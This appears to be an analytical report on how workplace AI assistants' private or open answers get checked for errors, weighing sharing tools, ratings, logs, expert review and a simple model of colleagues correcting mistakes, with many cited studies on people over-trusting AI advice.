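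Bernstein's operators repeated the same task 2,400 times a shift and understood it better than the managers who wrote the rules, but someone who asks an assistant a question usually knows less than the colleagues who might be watching.

The factory could also detect mistakes made in private. Its computers counted defect-free output throughout, so a bad idea tried behind the curtain would soon have lowered the count. The count also led people to good ideas. After about a month, analysts noticed that the curtained lines were doing better, and people went in to find out why. A company has no comparable count of how many of an assistant's private answers were right.

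The warning about audiences does carry over from the factory. Managers who can read every message may see only what staff are willing to show them, much as the factory's managers saw workers perform the official method. Staff who must use an assistant in public could ask a private chatbot their naive questions first, then post a polished one. The interviewees who removed traces of AI from their work were already doing something similar.

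In a 40-person channel that includes their manager, the engineer may also leave out that they have already deployed twice, which the assistant and colleagues need to know. The engineer could be more willing to mention it in a private exchange, but the same is true of a smaller channel, where colleagues could still correct the answer. Bernstein's results support the semiprivate setting that Erickson and Kellogg recommended better than they support one-to-one replies.

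### Who reads the error

The remaining argument for private replies is that they limit who sees an assistant's mistakes. The engineer knows which service failed, what changed that morning and how urgent the problem is. An answer posted in the channel stays in its history, and a colleague who finds it by searching three months later knows none of this and may apply it to a different failure. A private reply, including any error in it, stays out of that history and gives the other 39 members nothing extra to read.

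Private answers may also sometimes be more accurate, since they can draw on a restricted document that contains the correction. Glean leaves such documents out of its open answers, which helps prevent leaks.

But the person who asks a question is often the least able to judge the reply, even if they know the context. The engineer knows everything about the failed deployment except that the migration changed what the error means, and they would need to know that to notice the mistake.

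Recent experiments suggest that people accept wrong answers from AI even when they could work out the right one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes more thought. In their first experiment, conducted in a laboratory, about two-thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some problems correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

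Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When it gave them wrong advice, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with one solved 71.0% when its advice was right and only 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers, although about half of the advice was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice.

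These people chose to consult the chatbot. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a situation closer to an unsolicited reply in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total, using questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

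In the last experiment, the wrong advice appeared on screen without anyone requesting it. With no money at stake, people who saw no advice declined to answer 35% of the time, and people who saw it declined 1%. The share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, so some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

The engineer's post in the channel was a way of saying "I don't know". The engineer will stop looking if they react to a private reply as these participants did.

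Neither set of experiments shows how often staff accept wrong answers at work. Participants had no colleagues to ask and little to lose, and the researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a usable product's would be. An engineer with a broken deployment has more reason to check. Higher stakes help, but not enough to solve the problem. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people who saw the unrequested advice got 14% right, still about half the share among those who didn't see it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a small bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected bad advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

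Feedback at work is rarely immediate, so a company that relies on private answers would need some other way to get people to check them. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to assistants that people use through an organisation, including employers' knowledge tools, but found few direct studies of them. In related settings, general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Citing sources worked better because it made checking easier. Explanations without sources could make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

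Links to sources would not necessarily help the engineer catch the mistake. Glean would link to the old troubleshooting article, which would confirm the assistant's answer, so a careful engineer who read it could become more convinced that the wrong answer was right.

The same experiments are a reason to worry about open replies, because colleagues who know nothing about the migration may believe the assistant as readily as the engineer does.

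## The case for private answers with later sharing and review

If only a few people in a channel would doubt a wrong answer, posting it there is an unreliable way to reach them. A company could instead let the assistant answer in private and have someone suitable check the answer afterwards. In *Workplace AI has a visibility problem. Here's how to fix it*, Wong similarly argues that colleagues don't need to read a worker's whole conversation with an AI, but that once they rely on the result they need its context, such as its sources and any remaining uncertainty.

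By that standard, the engineer with the 500 error can keep the exchange private only until they deploy again, because other people depend on the service. That may be minutes away, so the timing of a check matters as much as who does it. The table lists seven possible substitutes for a colleague who happens to read the answer.

| Substitute | Who sees the answer | When | Errors it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
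| Share button | The channel, or people the asker picks | When the asker decides to share it | Any that those readers recognise |
| Anonymous posting | The same people, without the asker's name | When the asker decides to share it | The same, including in answers to embarrassing questions |
| Short summary | A few colleagues or a manager, who see only the gist | When two people's work overlaps, or weekly | Those that survive into the summary |
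| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | The asker, then whoever runs the assistant | At once, or after the answer fails | Those the asker notices |
| Administrators' logs | Administrators and compliance staff | When someone investigates | Mostly those that have already caused trouble |
| Sampled expert review | A subject expert, for a fraction of answers | Days or weeks later | Subtle ones, if they recur |
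| Automatic checks | Nobody but the asker | Before the asker reads it | Those that software can test, such as dead links |

### Sharing by choice

CHOIR, a Slack assistant that researchers built for university laboratories, gives askers more control over sharing than Glean's "Post in thread" button does. According to *CHOIR* (2025), a student who has received an answer can post the whole exchange to a question-and-answer channel or send it to chosen people, with the lab's director selected by default. The student can add a comment, preview the post and replace their name with "A team member". If someone replies to an anonymous direct message, CHOIR passes the reply back without revealing who asked.

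When a private answer is shared, readers see it next to the question, so they can object to a particular claim without having to write an answer from scratch. In a month-long trial in four labs, two students responded to an anonymous question with their own experiences, and their director had CHOIR add what they wrote to the lab's documentation. The private answer had led to a better shared record, as advocates of this approach hope.

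CHOIR's users shared few of their answers, however, and posted more than half of those anonymously. Anonymity has limits in a small group. One new student asked anonymously when the first stipend would arrive, and a lab with one or two newcomers could probably guess who had asked. Anonymity would not help the engineer, whose name is already on the question in the channel.

The greater difficulty with a share button is that people who believe an answer have no reason to ask others to check it. The engineer might still post the answer to be helpful, and the colleague might then correct it, but people tend to try a fix before they share it. Stanford University IT advises Slackbot users to check the source citations before sharing information widely. This helps stop mistakes from spreading, but someone who can't judge an answer needs to share it first so that others can check it.

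A company could have the assistant post each private answer in the thread after ten minutes unless the asker stops it. The asker would see the answer first and wouldn't have to remember to share it. Ten minutes could still be too long to wait during a deployment, and the assistant would have to leave out of the post anything drawn from documents that the rest of the channel can't read.

### What a summary can carry

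People may object less to sharing a summary than a whole conversation. The knowledge workers in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) were less willing to release conversations than other work materials for reuse by colleagues or AI systems. One called conversations "more unpredictable and less controlled" than finished work, and another worried about readers taking them out of context. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts.

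Morris and Maes (2026), in *InquiryBits*, explored how little people could share and still find colleagues working on the same problem. Their prototype has three layers:

- Topic signature: software on the user's own computer extracts topic labels from the AI conversations that the user has made eligible, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It looks for overlaps with other people inside a circle the user has chosen, which can be as narrow as close collaborators or as wide as the organisation. Nobody else sees the conversation.
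- Sharing prompt: when two conversations overlap, both users receive an invitation to share a topic label or short synopsis. They exchange these details and their contact information only if both agree.
- AI context bridge: users can also let their AI systems exchange more of the conversation with each other, without showing it to another person.

If the colleague who worked on the migration had been discussing it with an AI that week, InquiryBits could match her conversation with the engineer's and put the two in touch. That is more dependable than hoping she reads every message in a busy channel. But it would find no match if she remembered the work and had not discussed it with an AI. Even with a match, she would need a synopsis saying that the engineer plans to wait and deploy again, because a label such as "deployment errors" would give her nothing to correct.

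Morris and Maes recruited 80 professionals online, all of whom used AI chat tools at work, 60% of them daily. Each imported a real, recent work conversation with ChatGPT into the prototype. An AI model then picked a point at which a match might occur, and the participant saw a notice that someone else had had a related conversation. Participants made two decisions about whether to share, one after seeing only a topic label for their conversation and one after seeing the label and a longer synopsis. The order varied.

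They agreed to share 92.5% of the time, and the amount of detail made no significant difference. When asked what they would want from a real system, 48% chose the topic with a summary, 18% chose the topic alone and 33% wanted to decide each time. Some of those who wanted more detail said it would help them judge whether a colleague's work was relevant.

The audience mattered much more. Average comfort with sharing was 5.97 for close collaborators, 5.45 for the immediate team, 3.80 for the department and 2.65 for the whole company, and each drop was statistically significant. The paper's text doesn't state the scale, but it probably ran from 1 to 7, since the highest average is close to 6. If so, comfort was slightly below the midpoint for the department. The engineer's 40-person channel is probably between a team and a department in size, and one participant remarked that 50 people is a lot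 to vouch for.

Participants also liked having software between them and their colleagues. Of those who chose to share, 87% also turned on the AI context bridge. 59% of participants found the bridge more comfortable than contacting a colleague directly, while 22% found it less comfortable. The bridge could correct the engineer without anyone reading the exchange, if the colleague's AI had information about the migration. But participants repeatedly worried about not knowing what one AI was sending the other, and outdated advice passed on this way would be even harder to catch.

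### Why a simulated match proves little

In InquiryBits, the matched person did not exist and participants knew that nobody else would see their chat, so agreeing to share carried no social risk. At work, pressing the same button would show a particular colleague that they had needed help with a particular problem. One participant imagined feeling "like a fraud" for asking about something others might expect them to know. Almog's remote workers changed how they used AI when a real evaluator could see them do it.

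Sharing brought no benefit either, since no colleague wrote back. Participants couldn't find out whether a match leads to useful advice or to repeated interruptions. They also chose which conversation to import and presumably avoided their most embarrassing one. They saw only two prompts, while an employee might see them for months.

Morris and Maes suspect that curiosity explains much of the 92.5%, and consider people's answers about whether they would adopt a real system a better guide. 32% said they would, 47% said they would on certain conditions, 16% said maybe and 5% said no. The conditions were mostly about control over what the system shares and with whom. The ranking of audiences is probably the most reliable result, because real consequences would likely make people more wary of a large audience. But the study measured willingness to share, and nobody in it had a chance to correct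 an error. Avoiding duplicated work was the top reason for sharing for 48% of participants, which suggests that they saw the system as a way to save time rather than as a check on the AI.

A different kind of summary goes to whoever is responsible for the documentation. One of CHOIR's users suggested sending the professor a weekly summary of students' questions with identifying details removed, and another wanted students to be able to leave their questions out. Such a summary could show that several people had asked about deployment errors, but it would reveal the bad advice only if it included the assistant's answers. *CHOIR* also warns that records of who asks what can become a form of workplace surveillance, especially in groups too small for anonymity.

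### Ratings depend on the asker

Pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes less effort than sharing an answer, but people rarely do it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns and gave at least one rating in about 2% of conversations. The researchers also tried to infer satisfaction from the tone of a developer's next message, which gave an estimate for about 8% of turns and agreed with human judges three-quarters of the time.

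More ratings wouldn't solve the underlying problem. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one. The engineer would have been satisfied until the second deployment failed. A thumbs-down could then warn whoever maintains the assistant, if the message was still on the screen.

Experiments with planted errors give a rough idea of how many mistakes people notice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants said they had noticed the specific error in 50% of faulty responses but named it in their change requests for only 38%, so some errors go unreported even after someone has seen them. When the assistant had first asked clarifying questions, the figures were 40% and 30%, although those differences could be due to chance.

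People most need another reader for the errors they miss themselves. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concluded that students catch obvious mistakes in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar fields. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults, many of whom reported comparing AI output with other online sources. That works for public facts, but the engineer can't look up last month's migration online.

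Ratings can make a wrong answer look like a success. Uber's assistant, Genie, answers questions in the company's Slack help channels. *Genie* (Zhu, Fu and Li, 2024) describes four buttons under each reply, which mark the problem as resolved, the answer as partly helpful, the answer as wrong or irrelevant, or the question as one only a person could deal with. The ratings go to a dashboard, and Uber reported a helpfulness rate of 48.9%. If Genie wrongly told an engineer that an error would go away on its own, the engineer might well press "Resolved", and the dashboard would count the bad advice as a success.

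Genie also lets users contact the engineer on call, who is paid to respond and may know the system. This is a better safeguard than a rating because it brings in someone with relevant knowledge before the asker acts. But the asker still has to doubt the answer enough to contact the engineer.

Slackbot's ratings end up further from the people who could use them. If a company allows feedback, a thumbs-down report goes to Slack with at least the user's last message. Slack uses these reports to find patterns and improve the product, but its staff are no more likely than the engineer to know about the migration.

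### What a log contains and who reads it

A log can preserve an answer after it disappears from the asker's screen. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of Claude Tag sessions in channels and direct messages. According to Anthropic, a transcript includes the messages Claude was shown and who sent them, earlier versions of edited messages, the material Claude retrieved, and everything Claude said and did. If Claude had answered the engineer, a reviewer could see the advice and trace it to the outdated source.

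The reviewer would first have to find the right session. Claude Tag's records of who asked for what are spread across several places, and Anthropic says no log lists every task and who asked for it. An administrators' page covers scheduled work, saved memory and network activity. According to Anthropic's training material, separate audit logs record events without the text of prompts or answers, so the reviewer could use them to confirm that something happened but not that the advice was wrong.

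Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says the transcripts are intended for compliance reviewers and lists uses such as eDiscovery, the collection of electronic records for legal cases. These reviewers look for leaked data or misconduct. One of them could read the engineer's whole exchange and see a polite question, a confident answer and a working link to a company document.

A log makes it possible to find an error later. The main objection to relying on later review is that the colleague who would recognise the error has no access to the transcripts and no reason to request them. Opening the logs to everyone would expose the conversations people consider most sensitive and bring back the pressures that led them to ask in private.

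A company could give her a narrower view. Software could pick out private answers about deployment and send them, without the askers' names, to the team that runs the deployment system. InquiryBits already matches conversations by topic, and the same method could match answers to experts. The team would see only the small part of the log that it could judge.

### A reviewer's duty to look

To the claim that open channels do better, defenders of later review can fairly reply that reviewers are required to check answers and onlookers are not. The engineer's colleague left the question to someone else, and she could have left a visible answer unchecked too. If checking answers about deployment were part of her job, she would be neglecting that duty by staying silent.

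Meta has tested how much it helps to give one person this duty. When an engineer there asked a whole team to review a code change, each member could assume that someone else would do it. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Meta responded by also assigning one person to each such change, picked at random from the three reviewers its software ranked highest. This largely removed the problem, and reviews of changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before. Meta adopted the method for every change assigned only to a team.

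Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser complicates this. Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, analysed about 66,000 code changes and found that review requests sent to a group were associated with fewer regressions (faults in features that used to work) than requests sent to individuals, with almost no difference in speed. Developers in a focus group said that group requests also spread the work more evenly and gave new reviewers a chance to learn.

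The study is observational. Kucera and colleagues controlled for the size and type of each change, the team and many other factors, but developers may still have sent different kinds of work to groups than to individuals. A plausible explanation for the result, though, is that a group request lets whoever knows the code best pick it up, while a developer who names one person may choose badly.

The Meta and Mozilla findings are compatible if what matters is that a request stays open until someone deals with it. A Mozilla developer can't normally merge a change until a reviewer has accepted it, even when the request went to a group. Nobody has to respond to a message in a chat channel, and it scrolls away whether or not anyone has read it. A company that wants private answers checked might therefore do best to put them in a queue for the team that knows the subject, and name an individual only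 if answers are going unreviewed.

Unlike this queue, code review can catch a mistake before the change takes effect. To stop the engineer's second deployment, someone would have to approve the assistant's answer before the engineer read it, which would remove most of the speed of asking an assistant. The delay might be worthwhile for advice to delete data or deploy again, but not for most questions.

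The law rarely requires anyone to review an assistant's answers. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that use a "high-risk" system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to what the engineer's company needs. But an assistant that answers technical questions isn't normally high-risk. In the workplace, that category mainly covers systems for decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and for monitoring and evaluating staff. An employer that used software to score employees on their questions could fall under these rules, so the Act may be more likely to apply to a review of employees' private questions than to a review of the assistant's answers.

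### Sampling by experts

Subject experts can't read everything an assistant writes. Genie answered over 70,000 questions between September 2023 and October 2024, or roughly 5,400 a month. If Uber's experts checked a random 5% of these and spent five minutes on each, they would read about 270 answers a month, which would take more than 22 hours. If an outdated article had misled one person, the experts would have a 5% chance of finding the mistake. If it had misled 20 people, the experts would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 answers.

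Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a bad article that keeps misleading people, but it does little to protect the first person misled. Reviewers could improve their chances by concentrating on answers that rely on old documents or concern recently changed systems.

Uber's published expert review took place before launch, not on a sample of live answers. *Enhanced Agentic-RAG* (Chakraborty, Settles and Raghavendra, 2025) describes how experts wrote more than 100 test questions before Uber put Genie into its security and privacy channels. Many of Genie's answers were incomplete or wrong, so Uber delayed the wider launch and rebuilt how Genie found and used documents. The share of acceptable answers then rose by 27% and incorrect advice fell by 60%, both relative to the earlier version. Colleagues reading a channel would not have tested the assistant so systematically.

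It was also expensive, and evaluating a single round of changes often took weeks. Uber cut this to minutes with an AI judge that scores each answer from 0 to 5, guided by the experts' earlier responses. However, the judge's standard is only as current as those responses. If an expert had approved "wait and deploy again" before the migration, the judge could give full marks to the bad advice the engineer received.

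### What software can check

Automatic checks are the only substitute that can examine every private answer before the asker reads it. One such check scans Slackbot's responses for links to nonexistent files and messages and for references to nonexistent people and channels. Slack replaces each with a label such as "Link not found" and tells the user to review the rest of the answer carefully. The warning is useful because an answer with one invented link often contains other invented material.

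The engineer's answer would pass, because the troubleshooting article is real and the link works. Slack also suggests asking the same question in a new chat to see whether the answers match, but the engineer would probably get the same advice from the same article. Slack's other safeguards, including filters for phishing links and unsafe content and checks on output format, deal with other kinds of failure.

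An AI judge could assess the content, although it may miss things that matter to users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers had AI models improve responses with and without user feedback. The versions made with feedback fixed the targeted problems more often, but in most settings an AI judge preferred the versions made without it. A company using such a judge to screen private answers could reject corrections its staff supplied.

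A simpler check might have helped the engineer more. Software could compare the article's date with the date of the last major change to Deploy Orchestrator, and warn that the advice is older than the migration and that someone should confirm it. This would work without determining which advice was correct.

### Making an agent's activity visible

Several recent proposals would let people choose an audience for each exchange with an AI. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) examined people who share an AI account and can see one another's chats, which leads some to snoop and others to censor themselves. It proposes three levels of visibility (private, group and public), lockable threads, and a temporary mode that leaves no lasting record. In *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026), people writing a document together preferred an editor that showed them more of each other's prompts. Seven of the 16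 participants wanted an easy way to see which parts of the text AI had written. The participants were close collaborators, the audience that InquiryBits' participants were also most comfortable with.

Current products offer parts of this. Slack has a tab where people can return to their own sessions with agents and check the status of conversations they share with others. Anthropic says a company that doesn't want private exchanges with Claude Tag can turn off direct messages, but this also removes the private option for people who are embarrassed to ask in public.

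Claude Tag's handling of code suggests another approach, which is to attach the context to the action. When Claude proposes a change to a company's code, the proposal links back to the Slack thread that led to it, so a reviewer can see the reasoning when deciding whether to approve the change. A deployment tool could similarly require the engineer to give a reason for deploying again and show it to the team responsible. The private exchange could stay private, and the team would see the claim that the error was transient before the deployment went ahead. This would work only for actions that pass through a tool with such a step. Much of the advice an assistant gives is used in ways that are harder to intercept, such as in a figure in a presentation or a remark to a colleague over lunch.

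## Do colleagues correct the errors they can see?

Colleagues in an open channel can correct an assistant's bad answer within minutes, whereas an expert who reviews the assistant's answers may read it days too late. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how likely colleagues are to correct it.

### A model of correction

Suppose a channel has n members besides the asker. Each reads a given answer with probability r, can spot the error in it with probability k, and speaks up about an error they have spotted with probability s. Any one member then corrects the answer with probability rks. If members act independently, the chance that none corrects it is (1 − rks)^n, so the chance of at least one correction is 1 − (1 − rks)^n.

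If n = 40, r = 0.25, k = 0.10 and s = 0.30, each member has a 0.75% chance of correcting the answer, and the chance that at least one does is about 26%. These values are guesses for illustration. The engineer's channel has 39 other members, which makes the chance 25%. On average, about four of the 40 could spot the error, one of those four reads the answer, and she speaks up roughly three times in ten. If s falls to 0.10 because people are shy of contradicting the assistant or each other, the chance of a correction drops to about 10%.

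Whether an open reply does less harm than a private one also depends on how many people need the answer. Suppose the engineer and three colleagues are all about to deploy. If the assistant posts a wrong answer openly, all four see it, and nobody corrects it 74% of the time, so it misleads about three people on average. Wrong private replies mislead one person if only the engineer asks, and all four if everyone asks separately and gets the same bad advice. Open and private replies mislead about the same number of people when three of the four ask.

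The table shows how the result for an open reply changes with the guesses.

| Situation | r | k | s | Chance of a correction | Average number misled, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 26% | 3.0 |
| People are more reluctant to speak up | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Twice as many people read the answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Three times as many could spot the error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 60% | 1.6 |
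| More people read it and more could spot the error | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 84% | 0.6 |

The open reply does better than a private reply to a single asker only if the chance of correction is above 75%, which is true only in the last row. A channel like that could plausibly exist among the six people who run the deployment system and a few dozen daily users. A general engineering channel is probably closer to the first two rows.

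The comparison assumes that everyone believes the assistant until someone corrects it, and then believes the correction. It also assumes that people who don't ask don't pick up the same bad advice elsewhere. Most importantly, it assumes that a correction reaches all four people before they act. With the starting values, the open reply would mislead about 3.5 people if half the corrections came too late to help anyone.

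It is also doubtful that colleagues' mistakes are independent. If everyone on the team learned about the 500 error from the same old troubleshooting article, they will all miss the mistake, and adding more of them to the channel won't help. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, gives an idea of how much this can matter. It combined individual diagnoses into simulated committees that decided by majority vote. Without AI help, individuals were right 67.8% of the time. Committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' mistakes had been independent, but they reached only 70.5%, about a third of the expected improvement.

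Dependence can also raise the chance that someone in the channel spots the error. The people who worked on the migration are probably more likely than others to read a message about deployment errors. The third row of the table gives a rough idea of the effect, since the chance depends on whether the four people who could spot the error read the answer, not on whether the other 36 do.

### Groups that see wrong advice

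Researchers have not measured r, k and s in a workplace channel, but several have compared how groups and individuals respond when an AI gives them wrong advice. In an early experiment, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), people on a crowdwork site predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone, and another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on a prediction.

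The algorithm was right on only 56.7% of the cases the researchers had selected. When it was wrong, individuals followed it 53% of the time and groups followed it 68% of the time. When it was right, individuals followed it 63% of the time and groups 76%, so the groups' extra trust helped them on some cases and hurt them on others. Overall accuracy was 55.3% for individuals and 57.8% for groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

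Under the correction model, one person who speaks up is enough to stop a group from following wrong advice. If that had been true in these chat rooms, a group would have followed wrong advice only when every member would have followed it alone, which would have happened about 21% of the time with independent members. Groups actually followed it more than three times as often, so many people who would have rejected the advice on their own must have kept quiet, changed their minds or given in.

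Some possible reasons appear in the chat logs. By default, the first message in each room was the algorithm's prediction, posted by a "risk analysis bot", and many groups began by discussing it. Some people cited the algorithm to support opinions they already held. Others used it to settle disagreements. One participant, for example, proposed, "let's just go with the machine". In a Slack thread, the assistant's open reply also comes first, and the conversation is likely to start from it.

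A channel differs from these groups in two ways that favour correction. Its members don't have to agree, so the colleague who knows about the migration can post her objection without having to persuade anyone. She also knows something the others don't, whereas the participants in the experiment were strangers with the same eight facts, and a dissenter could offer only another opinion. But many members of a channel won't see the advice, while nearly everyone in the experiment must have, because the software prompted people who went idle and eventually removed them.

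Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite. They gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had written its answers in advance, 13 right and six wrong, with nine right answers first to build trust. Some students worked alone with the chatbot and others in teams of four. Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. Individuals ended with 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the chatbot. Teams that saw its advice before talking got 79% right, and teams that talked first got 75%.

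The study is small, and the teams' lead over the chatbot could be due to chance. Natali and colleagues report 46 students and six teams, although their statistics imply seven. But the study's design suggests two reasons why its results differ from Chiang's. First, every student wrote down an answer before seeing the chatbot's, so the teams had several independent answers to compare with it, whereas Chiang's participants saw the prediction before they had formed a view. Second, one person can show another that the answer to a logic puzzle is correct, but Chiang's participants could not prove to each other that a stranger would reoffend.

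The engineer's question partly resembles both cases. The colleague can prove the assistant is wrong by pointing to the migration notes, much as a student can explain a puzzle. Everyone else in the channel is like Chiang's participants, because they see a confident answer before thinking about the question and have no particular reason to doubt it.

People who have already worked out the right answer are hard to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering contest could revise their answers after seeing advice from AI models. Teams whose first answer was right abandoned it after seeing the advice only 1.7% of the time, though this rose above 10% when the models agreed on the same wrong answer. This is encouraging about the colleague, who knew the answer before the assistant replied, but the engineer may be harder to correct. Teams that started out wrong and had one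 model agree with them turned down 64.5% of their chances to accept correct help. The engineer had already wondered whether the error was "supposed to be transient", and the assistant agreed, so a correction from the colleague would have to overcome both the engineer's own guess and the assistant's support for it.

Working together may also make people check less. Nizamani, Ziew and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, followed 96 undergraduates through six computing assignments that alternated between individual homework and team projects. They tracked how the students used AI and verified its output, and concluded that the students were less deliberate in teams. Students on a team, like members of a channel, can assume that someone else will check the AI's work.

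### Who can recognise the mistake

A person can know enough to spot an error and still miss it after reading a confident answer, so k is not the same as the share of members who have the relevant knowledge.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system look reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

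Experience therefore helped a lot, but seeing the machine's suggestion erased about half of the experts' advantage over it. These radiologists were examining each image closely because that was their task. A colleague who skims a thread between meetings pays less attention, although she may not need to pay much if the answer contradicts something she did last month.

The model also leaves out the problem that people object to correct answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants overrode the wrong advice 43.8% of the time under one version of the interface and 35.4% under another. Across the whole experiment, they rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. Changing the interface affected how willing they were to follow the AI, but did not make them better at telling when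 it was wrong.

If colleagues objected this indiscriminately, an open channel could do as much harm as good, because a mistaken "correction" under a right answer would mislead the same four people who needed that answer. In practice, people who contradict an assistant in front of their team are probably surer they are right than participants choosing between two options in an experiment. The reluctance that lowers s may therefore make the corrections that do appear more reliable. A company that successfully encouraged everyone to challenge the assistant might get more mistaken corrections as well as more valid ones.

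*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer to real work. A human worked with a lead AI agent and several specialised agents on X-ray experiments, and the researchers logged who introduced and who caught each error. The human caught 12% of the specialised agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These figures are low for a member of the team, but the other errors didn't necessarily go uncorrected. The lead agent made 41–48% of all catches, many of them of its own mistakes, and may have caught some errors before the human could.

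The human also made mistakes, including giving the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The lead agent caught both by comparing them with other information it had. A second agent that checked a workplace assistant's answers against the same documents the assistant used would have no other information to compare them with, but one of the engineer's colleagues remembers the migration.

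### Why someone who knows may stay silent

Even when one member of a group has the decisive information, the group often fails to use it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice, and the team can find the right one only by pooling facts individual members hold. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, describe three habits that hinder this. Teams bargain over the preferences they brought to the discussion and talk mostly about facts everyone already has, and individuals put more weight on information that someone else can confirm.

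The colleague's knowledge is at a disadvantage on the last two counts. Few people in the channel know about the migration, so it is unlikely to come up unless she raises it. If she does, there may be nobody else in the thread who can back her up, while the assistant can link to an article on the company's own site.

Zercher and colleagues gave a hidden-profile task to 215 people in 81 teams. Teams with a ChatGPT-based member that held all the relevant information chose more accurately than teams without AI. Teams whose AI had only part of the information did no better than teams without AI. An assistant that has found the old article but missed the migration notes is like the second kind of AI. It adds support for the wrong choice in the channel, and the team still depends on the colleague to contribute what only she knows.

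Conformity can also keep her quiet. In a classic type of experiment, people hear others give an obviously wrong answer and then must answer aloud themselves. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a paper on conformity in AI systems, cites results from Abrams and colleagues (1990). People adopted the wrong answer 32% of the time when the others' group identity played no part, 58% when the others belonged to their own group, and 8% when the others belonged to a rival group. Colleagues in a channel usually belong to the same group.

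This pressure may be weak when the assistant's reply first appears, however, because one assistant is not a majority. It grows once people react. If two senior engineers add a thumbs-up and the asker writes "thanks, makes sense", the colleague has to contradict three people as well as the assistant. Whether she speaks could therefore depend on the order in which people read the thread.

The makeup of the group also seems to matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of judges discussed questions and could change their answers. The judges included people and AI models. In panels with little diversity, a judge who alone had a well-founded answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone was wrong switched to the right one. This happened even when the judge with the well-founded answer had reported more confidence before the discussion.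 In diverse panels the pattern reversed. A channel with people from several teams may therefore be a better place to post an assistant's answer than one where everybody does the same job, although it will also contain more people who can't judge the answer.

The engineer's colleague said nothing for a more ordinary reason. She assumed someone else would reply. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané showed how strong this assumption can be. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until one of the speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

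If bystanders act independently, at least one of two who each act 62% of the time will help in 86% of cases, and at least one of five who each act 31% of the time will help in 84%. The victim is no better off with five witnesses than with one. The same thing happens in the correction model if s falls as n rises. If people spoke up 30% of the time in a channel of ten and 7.5% of the time in a channel of 40, the chance of a correction would be about 7% in both.

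The students on the intercom couldn't tell whether anyone else had gone for help, whereas a colleague reading the thread can see that nobody has objected. This ought to make her more willing to act, unless she takes the silence to mean that everyone else has checked the answer and found it correct. But a wrong answer about a deployment looks much less urgent than a seizure, and putting off a reply until after lunch may have the same effect as never sending it. Meta had trouble with code reviews requested from whole teams, which suggests that people do leave such work to one another in ordinary jobs. Naming one reviewer largely solved the problem.

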